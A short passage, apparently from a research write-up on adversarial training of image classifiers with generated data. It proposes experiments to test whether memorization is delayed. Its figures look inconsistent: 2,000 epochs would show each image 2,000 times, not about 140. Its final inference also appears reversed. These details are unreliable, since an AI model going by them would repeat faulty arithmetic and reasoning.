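Training with 500,000 generated images for about 2,000 epochs would test the delay explanation directly, because each image would appear about 140 times. It would take roughly 460 GPU-hours, less than the longest run with 20 million images. A second test would be to measure robust accuracy separately on the original training images. If the network resisted nearly every attack on those images while test accuracy stayed level, memorizing them would not be harmful in itself. If many attacks on them still succeeded, the extra data would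 be preventing the memorization.
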